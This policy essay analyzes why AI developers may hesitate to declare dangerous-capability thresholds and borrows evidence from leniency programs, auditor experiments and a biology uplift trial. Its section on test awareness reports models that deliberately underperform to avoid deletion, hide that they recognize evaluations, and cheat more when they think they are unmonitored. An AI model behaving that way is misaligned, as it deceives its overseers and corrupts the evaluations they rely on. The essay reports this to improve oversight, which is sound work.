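L may be smaller than supporters of legal protection suppose. Once a developer has built safeguards for one model, it can apply them to the next for much less. Suppose that in the invented example S has fallen to 5 and D to zero, while L is still 30. Conceding then costs 35, and denying costs 70 if the model is over the threshold. A developer that counted only its own costs would concede once it thought the model was more likely than not to be over the threshold. If L were zero, it would concede at a probability of about 7 percent. Developers with safeguards ready have repeatedly conceded, saying that they could not rule a capability out. This suggests that they either attach little weight to L or feel bound by their policies.

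These precautionary labels are weaker evidence of a developer's willingness to make burdensome concessions. OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since 2025 and applies much the same safeguards each time. Astra scored above OpenAI's guide levels on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. It kept the High label and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.8 partly by comparing it with Mythos Preview, and found that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability. Later concessions mostly repeat the first one, so counting each separately would overstate how candid developers are.

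### Few tests of the expensive thresholds

Anthropic has treated doubt differently at different thresholds. It applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. At the higher thresholds, where its old policy could have required a long pause, it decided that the models were still below them. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz called the decision to keep Opus 4.5 at the third safety level "non-trivial". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz again agreed with the result but thought the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

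We would expect this pattern from Karnofsky's account of the pressure. But Anthropic may have had less reason for doubt at the higher thresholds. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, accepted its conclusion on Opus 4.6. Still, a correct denial that a model has reached a threshold doesn't show whether the company would also have made an incorrect one.

OpenAI's highest thresholds have mostly gone untested too. In biology, Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional cutoffs on all four current tests for the Critical level. On one, in which the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material, it scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. On two others it fell much further short. OpenAI introduced three of the four tests with this model and set their cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it described as difficult. OpenAI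 also found Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement, although the model solved 78 percent of a set of real debugging problems from the company's research.

Astra's Critical finding in cybersecurity has caused the most disruption of any concession so far. The disruption lasted weeks, while Karnofsky had feared a pause of years. In November, Anthropic declared that the automated-research threshold had been reached, but only after it had removed the consequences that had so alarmed him. No developer is known to have conceded a finding that, under its own policy, would have led to a pause of a year or more.

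The largest gap in the record is that outsiders cannot see the concessions a company decided not to make. The published cases therefore come disproportionately from situations where the cost of conceding was low enough. They can show that a cost did not prevent a particular concession, but they provide little evidence of how many others it prevented.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

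The most useful evidence would be a developer's record, for each model, of when a test first suggested that the threshold was near, when the safeguards were ready, and when the responsible officials made the finding. If S is what holds developers back, they should tend to delay findings until the safeguards are ready, even when the test results were available much earlier. Some of Astra's dates are public, and they show no such delay. For GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders know that the safeguards took months but not when OpenAI first suspected that it would need them.

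If D matters more, a developer should concede more readily when its rivals have already conceded or when it has a comfortable lead, and less readily just before a competing launch. A few dozen findings with reliable dates might be enough to detect this pattern. The present record is too small, and only two companies made all the concessions in it.

Changes in the law would help to measure the effect of legal exposure. If it were the main obstacle, developers should have become vaguer or less willing to concede after California's law took effect. OpenAI made both of its major cybersecurity concessions after that date, which counts slightly against the theory. But its models were also improving quickly, and the same law penalizes false denials, so either factor could explain the concessions. Drafts would be better evidence. They would clearly show the influence of legal exposure if staff had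 written that a model had probably crossed a threshold and lawyers had changed this to say that the evidence was inconclusive.

Another approach is to give the developer's test results to reviewers who do not know which findings would have serious consequences for the developer. If the reviewers agreed with the developer about thresholds with modest consequences, but found that thresholds with serious consequences were crossed more often than the developer did, that would be strong evidence that the consequences had affected the developer's judgment. It would not show which consequence was responsible. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research resembles one such comparison, but METR knew the consequences of the finding.

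Companies are unlikely to publish their drafts, but regulators could require the date of each finding and of the first test result that prompted it. If California did this, it could check within a few years whether companies delay findings until safeguards are ready, without having to decide for itself whether any model was dangerous.

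## Does legal leniency bring out disclosures: evidence from other industries

No law yet gives AI developers much leniency for admitting that a model is dangerous, so their record cannot show whether leniency would bring out more admissions. Regulators in other industries have offered leniency for decades to polluters, pilots, price-fixers and manufacturers. Economists have also modeled when a company would accept such an offer, which helps explain why some programs have brought out serious problems and others mostly paperwork lapses.

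### How much leniency is enough

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can get companies to report their own breaches with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is 100 and the regulator catches one hidden breach in ten. A company that hides a breach then expects to pay 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the regulator charges 9.90 to companies that report themselves, reporting is slightly cheaper than hiding, but a company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about 10. The paper identifies two benefits: the regulator saves the expense of finding companies that report, and those companies face a certain charge instead of a chance of a much larger fine.

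A full pardon would also bring companies forward, but a company could then break the rule, report itself and pay nothing. The regulator can avoid this with partial leniency, charging companies that report themselves slightly less than the expected fine for hiding a breach. If the fine is 100 and the regulator catches half of all hidden breaches, a charge just under 50 is low enough. If it catches one in a hundred, the charge has to fall below 1, which deters almost nobody from breaking the rule. If it never catches anyone, even a full pardon gives a company no financial reason to report.

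### Why a company may prefer not to look

That calculation assumes that a company already knows it has broken the rule, but often it has to investigate to find out. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used Coors's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would otherwise never have known about.

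*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains why such cases discourage companies from investigating themselves. An audit produces documents and employees who know what it found, which make the regulator more likely to discover any problem the company doesn't fix. In one of the paper's examples, the regulator detects a problem 30 percent of the time if the company has investigated and 15 percent if it has not.

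Suppose a problem does 30 of harm, would take 20 to fix, and carries a fine of 100. A company that knows about the problem expects to pay 30 if it does nothing, so it spends the 20. A company that has not looked expects to pay only 15, which is less than the audit and the repair would cost together, so it does better not to look. Doubling the fine would make the company look, but companies would then spend up to 60 to fix problems that do 30 of harm.

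Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to charge a company less if it has investigated. Regulators can rarely observe how hard a company looked, but they do know how they found the problem. In the example, a revealing document leads to 70 percent of detections at companies that investigated and 20 percent at companies that did not. The regulator could charge one and a third times the harm when it relied on such a document, and eight times the harm when it did not. (The article's text gives the lower charge as one-third of the harm, but the sums balance only at one and a third.)

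| | Caught with a document | Caught without one | Expected fine, as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company investigated | 21% | 9% | 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 |
| Company did not | 3% | 12% | 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 |

Investigating no longer raises the company's expected fine, so the company has no reason to avoid investigating. A court could apply the same idea to AI by awarding lower damages when the victim's case depends on the developer's own test results, and higher damages when the developer had barely tested.

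Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing too. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company would earn 100 if customers knew it was safe, 20 if they knew it was risky, and 55 if they knew that nobody had tested it. If the company must disclose whatever it learns, testing brings in 60 on average, 5 more than not testing.

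Now suppose the company may keep quiet about a bad result. Customers will be suspicious of silence, so a silent company earns perhaps 50. A company that tests earns 75 on average, because it announces a good result and hides a bad one. Testing therefore earns it an extra 25, so it would pay 10 for a test that it would have skipped under compulsory disclosure. Customers learn of more good results but never of the bad ones, and Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

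The same holds under negligence law. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference in their model because the company compensates every customer it harms. That result would not hold in a catastrophe where most victims were not customers and the developer could not pay them all.

Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should require disclosure. This is a reason to combine any duty on AI developers to publish threshold findings with a minimum testing standard. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the duty by learning very little.

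### What polluters disclosed to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the most closely studied leniency program, its Audit Policy, since 1995. The policy reduces fines for companies that voluntarily discover violations, disclose them promptly, correct them and prevent them from happening again. According to *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007), a company has 21 days to disclose a violation and generally 60 days to correct it. EPA waives the whole punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, and 75 percent of it otherwise. The company still owes whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations do not qualify, and neither do violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger.

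By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA presented these totals as evidence of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the disclosures with the violations EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

| Source of the case | Share concerning reporting or notification | Average fine per violation, before any discount |
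|---|---|---|
| Disclosed under the Audit Policy | 91.5% | $5,674 |
| EPA's administrative cases | 17.7% | $17,800 |
| EPA's civil court cases | 3.7% | $527,236 |

Of the 600 disclosed violations in one group, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Companies very rarely disclosed actual emissions. Disclosed violations also drew lower fines than EPA's administrative cases under the same law in nearly every comparison, though fines are an imperfect measure of severity, partly because they include the money a company saved by not complying.

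The design of the discount may explain this pattern. Let F be the total fine, x the punitive share that EPA waives, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation itself. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that hides the violation expects to pay pF. Reporting saves money only if x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the punitive share must exceed 90 percent of the fine for a company to gain by reporting.

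A company that forgot to file a form has saved almost nothing, so its fine is nearly all punitive. A company that put off buying pollution-control equipment may have saved a great deal, and it would still owe that money after reporting. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation because EPA's data did not separate the punitive part of a fine from the part that recovers savings. The rule excluding serious harm would also have kept some serious violations out of the program. Companies may also have reported small violations to distract regulators from larger ones.

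### Whether leniency needed inspections behind it

Leniency worked better on companies that had reason to fear an inspection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or singled them out for extra scrutiny. Stafford found the same for hazardous waste, where frequently inspected facilities disclosed more often. This is what Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict.

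Companies that disclosed violations also received fewer inspections afterward, a benefit EPA had not promised. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) matched facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. After disclosing, a facility received 21 percent fewer inspections a year than its matches.

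The disclosers may have earned this through better compliance. In the five years after disclosure, the odds that an inspection would find no violation more than doubled relative to the matched facilities. Toffel and Short acknowledged that inspectors may instead have been more forgiving toward companies they had come to trust. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reported that environmental performance had also improved, which makes real improvement more likely.

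The studies differ on which facilities benefited more from disclosing. In Toffel and Short's sample, facilities with clean records got 27 percent fewer inspections after disclosing, while those with recent violations got no significant reduction. Stafford found that facilities with poor records benefited more. The results may differ because the two studies covered different environmental laws. Stafford's result is more worrying because it suggests that a company with a bad record could disclose something strategically to keep inspectors away. An AI regulator could guard against this by not reducing its scrutiny of a developer merely because the developer had disclosed something.

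### Protecting the audit or pardoning the violation

American states have tried stronger protections than the EPA's. Some made environmental audits privileged, so opponents could not use them as evidence. Others gave complete immunity from penalties to companies that reported and corrected violations. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003.

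In Guerrero and Innes's main comparison, audit privilege was associated with emissions about 16 percent lower than average, and complete immunity with emissions about 12 percent higher. After accounting for the influence of each year's emissions on the next, the estimates shrank to about 8 percent lower and 4.5 percent higher. Guerrero and Innes's explanation is that both protections encourage companies to audit themselves, but immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent violations. More limited penalty reductions, modeled on EPA's policy, were associated with lower emissions, though the result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

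This is the best evidence that protecting a candid record can do good where pardoning the conduct does harm, but it is not very secure. Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had privilege laws, and only four states had privilege alone, so there were few chances to observe either protection by itself. Adding the two main estimates gives a net fall in emissions of about 4 percent for a state with both. States also chose their own laws, and those that adopted immunity may have been friendlier to industry in other ways. Guerrero and Innes controlled for lasting differences between states and for voting patterns, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

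### Pilots and price-fixers

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but the warning reached only United's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes. They send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

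Most of these reports concern mistakes that hurt nobody, but as the United crew's experience shows, a harmless mistake can reveal a deadly hazard. The system's popularity does not prove that leniency makes pilots candid. Pilots know that radar or an air traffic controller may already have recorded a mistake, so reporting it is an easy way to protect themselves in case it was. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to evaluate the system's effectiveness.

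Antitrust leniency has exposed serious crimes. Under a US Justice Department policy dating from August 1993, the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins automatically avoids criminal prosecution. The other members get no such guarantee, so each has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose the government alone has a 10 percent chance of discovering the cartel, and a member thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its partner will confess. The possibility of a confession raises the chance of exposure from 10 percent to 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 percent, so the offer of leniency makes it riskier to hide the cartel.

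Nathan Miller tested the program's effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using twenty years of federal cartel cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred their number from the pattern of discoveries. Discoveries rose soon after the 1993 change and later fell below their earlier level, as they would if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using a model, Miller estimated that cartels became 62 percent more likely to be discovered and that companies formed 59 percent fewer of them. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, because discoveries could also have fallen if the surviving cartels hid better.

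Even here, the success of leniency depended on severe penalties, including prison for executives, and on accomplices who could expose one another. Under a 2004 law, a company that receives leniency and cooperates with the people it overcharged still owes them their actual losses, but not three times that amount.

### Medical apologies and product recalls

A doctor's admission of an error, like a developer's concession, can help a victim sue. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began investigating possible errors, admitting those it found, and offering compensation. The hospitals had no special immunity. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. But the study only compared one institution before and after the change, and malpractice claims were also falling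 elsewhere in Michigan.

Many states have tried to encourage candor by passing laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined a large insurer's malpractice claims and found that the laws did not reduce them. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued, while surgeons saw no substantial change.

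A likely reason is that an apology can alert a patient to an error they would never have suspected. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still obtain the medical records and hire an expert. A rule that kept a developer's concession out of court would have the same weakness. Neither medical study counted how many errors doctors disclosed, so the evidence covers only the consequences of candor for doctors.

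The US Consumer Product Safety Commission offers manufacturers a different kind of protection. When a company reports a hazard, the commission's staff normally make a preliminary finding on whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury. Under the Fast Track program, which began in 1995, the staff skip that finding if the company is ready to start a recall within 20 working days. The company can then recall the product without an official statement that it was defective, but injured customers can still sue.

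Fast Track recalls often involve serious hazards, such as fires and choking. But federal law requires companies to report a substantial hazard within 24 hours of learning about it, so they do not enter the program purely by choice. In 2021, companies in the Gree appliance group agreed to pay $91 million for failing to report promptly that their dehumidifiers could catch fire. A company facing such penalties might have recalled its product without the program, so we cannot tell from the number of Fast Track recalls how many the program caused.

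AI developers already do something similar when they apply safeguards to a model without determining that it needs them. A regulator could accept this in place of a formal finding, provided the developer acted by a fixed deadline. Safeguards would be in place sooner, but governments and other developers would learn less about what the model can do.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

A polluter or price-fixer that comes forward has broken the law, so the government has a penalty to reduce. A developer that concedes that its model has a dangerous capability has usually broken no law, and legal leniency would not reduce the cost of safeguards and delay. EPA's program suggests that the costs leniency leaves in place could matter a great deal. Polluters still owed the money they had saved by breaking the rules, which may be why they seldom reported emissions. A developer would likewise have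 to give up what it could earn by releasing the model without safeguards, however lenient the courts were.

Leniency would suit a developer that had already done something wrong, such as publishing a denial that its own test results contradicted. A regulator could offer a reduced fine to any developer that corrected a false finding before someone else exposed it. If the full fine were 100 and the chance of exposure one in four, a reduced fine of just under 25 would make correction worthwhile. The offer would have to explicitly cover the most serious capabilities, because a program that excluded them, as EPA's excludes serious harm, might mainly bring in reports of paperwork errors. Leniency would not address cases where staff sincerely believed a doubtful denial.

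A false denial may also be harder to detect than pollution, because an inspector can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but a model's dangerous ability may leave no trace outside the company until someone uses it. The gravest harms have not occurred, so regulators cannot study past disasters to learn which findings were wrong. They also cannot rely on damages after a disaster, because the harm could far exceed what the developer is worth. Penalties for hiding or misreporting test results would work better, because inspectors can look for hidden or misreported results before anyone is hurt.

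The small number of leading developers makes such inspections easier. The air pollution regulators in Toffel and Short's study had thousands of facilities to cover and inspected each about once a year on average, while an AI regulator could examine every leading developer closely. But with so few companies, nobody could repeat the study's comparison of 688 disclosers with thousands of similar facilities, so lawmakers would have to judge a leniency program from a handful of cases.

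Antitrust leniency would be hard to copy because one developer seldom has evidence about a rival's unreleased model. Employees and outside testers are more likely to know when a developer falsely denies a dangerous capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbor, which shields them from liability under stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues proposed protecting safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. These measures would protect the people who check a developer's findings, not the developer. But they could make leniency for developers more effective, because a developer that expects someone to expose a false denial has more reason to correct it first.

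## Do outside assessors report truthfully, and can they measure the danger

An outside body can improve on a developer's own threshold finding only if it can detect the danger and is willing to report it. Economists have studied whether assessors report honestly in pollution control and bond rating, where others could check the assessors' work. Evidence about whether assessors can detect the danger has to come from AI testing, and it is less encouraging.

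### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

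Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
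- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors, judged by these repeat checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

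The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants and found that the auditors' reports were largely made up. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants met the legal limit, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent exceeded the limit and only 19 percent were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

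Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. But auditors still reported airborne particle levels in the band just below the limit at 39 percent of plants, while the colleges found such levels at 14 percent.

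About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when a reading was only slightly over. More honest reports seem to have changed behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

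Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the college engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

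### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

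The average rise was modest, about a fifth of a rating category. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The largest AI developers would also be valuable clients with a lot at stake in the finding.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable explanation of the higher ratings. After the agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. A company may tell more to an agency it has a contract with. An AI developer might likewise be more open with an assessor it had chosen, which would matter a good deal if access were voluntary but less if a law compelled it.

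Assessors can face pressure from their shareholders as well as from whoever pays for the assessment. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* found that Moody's became more favorable to issuers, relative to S&P, after it sold shares to the public in 2000. Both agencies had already been charging issuers for decades. The paper found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. An AI assessor with outside shareholders could face the same pressure to bring in revenue.

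### An assessor that the developer hires

Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, each very large developer would hire its own licensed verifier (IVO). That arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the one that worked.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed bodies |
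| How the assessor earns its fee | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat fee | The developer retains it, under conflict rules still to be written |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | A random 20 percent of readings | If the Under Secretary of Commerce orders one |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |
| Loss of license for bad work | Possible | Possible | Required in some cases |

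The bill bans tying an auditor's pay to the result, so a developer can't pay only for a favorable report. But the developer can still choose the auditor, negotiate the fee, and hire someone else the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client still has much the same reason to be lenient.

The ban also covers only the annual compliance auditor, not IVOs, whose judgment matters more. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations, which could perhaps require standard fees. Random assignment would probably need an amendment, since the bill requires the developer to retain its IVO. Assignments might also have to last several years, because an assessor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

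The bill would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but would not require any. Whether the threat of losing a license made IVOs report honestly would depend largely on how often the Under Secretary ordered them.

Suppose an IVO's license is worth 50 in future business, and the IVO has doubts about a client's safeguards. If it reports them, it has a 40 percent chance of losing the client, which is worth 10, so reporting costs it 4 on average. If it keeps quiet, it has a 5 percent chance of being found out and losing its license, which costs it 2.5 on average, so it keeps quiet. If the government repeated one assessment in five and always caught such omissions, keeping quiet would cost 10 on average, and the IVO would report its doubts. These numbers are invented, but auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certification for false reports,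 and this did little to deter them until someone began checking their reports.

If checks are frequent, the threat of revocation could make IVOs too cautious. The bill penalizes an IVO for missing a weakness but sets no comparable penalty for an honest false alarm. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, with a remedy for each, and the government would struggle to tell the serious warnings from the defensive ones. Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for matching the repeat checks, so they had no such reason to exaggerate. But such a bonus requires a reliable measurement to compare the assessor's finding with.

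### A biology trial that left the question open

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney about ten days after the auditor and expect a similar reading. An assessor of hacking ability can similarly check a result by running the exploit again. In biology, an outside assessor has only the same kinds of test as the developer, and so faces the same zone of ambiguity.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers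 that block dangerous requests.

The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Other results favored AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times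 as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

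The trial also provides little evidence about more experienced users or later models. Participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial required. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

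The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had given stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Nine months later, a separate research team had published a careful experiment, but an honest reader could still have argued for either conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, helped pay for the trial and advised on it but had no authority over its design. The funding probably did not cause the ambiguity, which arose mainly because the tasks were too difficult for nearly everyone.

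### Models that recognize a test

Assessors also have to consider whether a model behaves differently during a test. Anthropic reviews its models' internal workings during automated audits of their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for test awareness in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. These audits examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives its user, so the figure matters most for findings about misalignment. Most threshold findings concern what a model can do, and test awareness puts those at risk only if the model holds back.

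Models have occasionally underperformed on tests deliberately. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time in British government testing, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. An assessor who reads only the model's answers would usually miss that it had recognized the test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

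As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in one test environment, but in 7 percent when the prompt stated that the environment measured its behavior. The same statement made almost no difference to the previous model's cheating rate.

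Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings to deal with this problem. For a capability finding, an assessor would also need permission to train the model further on the test tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. Few developers would give an outsider that much access unless the law required it.

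### Access, staff and cost

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Older industries normally have independent auditors who draw extensively on confidential records, and even the best AI assessments lack them. When a developer does give deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic, for instance, relied entirely on the company's own report. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also judge that the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, so for now an auditor cannot rule out that a determined developer has deceived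 it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the industry's view, describes outside assessment as particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, when safeguards are new, and in specialized or classified fields where the developer lacks expertise. It adds that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. But if the developer relies on its own tests to decide which models are close to a threshold, no outsider will examine a dangerous model that the developer has wrongly placed far below it.

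The Forum also acknowledges that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Few figures on assessors' staff and prices are public, but other figures give some indication of scale. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the government-backed institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The biology trial used roughly 23,000 hours of paid participant time to study models from one summer. Gujarat's reform, by contrast, cost an estimated $1,300 per plant.

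The FRONTIER Act seems written to allow for a shortage of assessors. Developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. IVOs could subcontract specialized work, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand. A shortage would make it harder for developers to shop around, but it would also weaken the threat that an IVO could lose its license. If only two IVOs could assess the largest developers, the government would be reluctant to revoke either one's license.

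### A fixed rule for doubtful cases

Even an honest and well-staffed assessor will sometimes have to report that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a policy treated a model as dangerous unless a trial ruled out that it at least doubled a beginner's chance of success. In the biology trial, the plausible range for the change in that chance ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models would count as over the threshold. If the policy instead required proof that the models helped at all, they would count as under it, because the range includes values below 1. Under either rule, the developer and an outside body would have to reach the same finding from the same data.

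The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants. A developer that must rule out a danger has a reason to pay for a larger trial, since a more precise result might free it from the safeguards. If someone else must prove the danger, a small, inconclusive trial serves the developer's interests.

To illustrate the downside of a strict rule, suppose that tests are inconclusive for 100 models, 30 of which are dangerous. These numbers are also invented.

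| Who or what decides | Dangerous models that get safeguards (of 30) | Safe models that get safeguards (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| A developer under pressure | 3 | 7 |
| An honest assessor with weak evidence | 18 | 28 |
| A rule that treats every doubtful model as dangerous | 30 | 70 |

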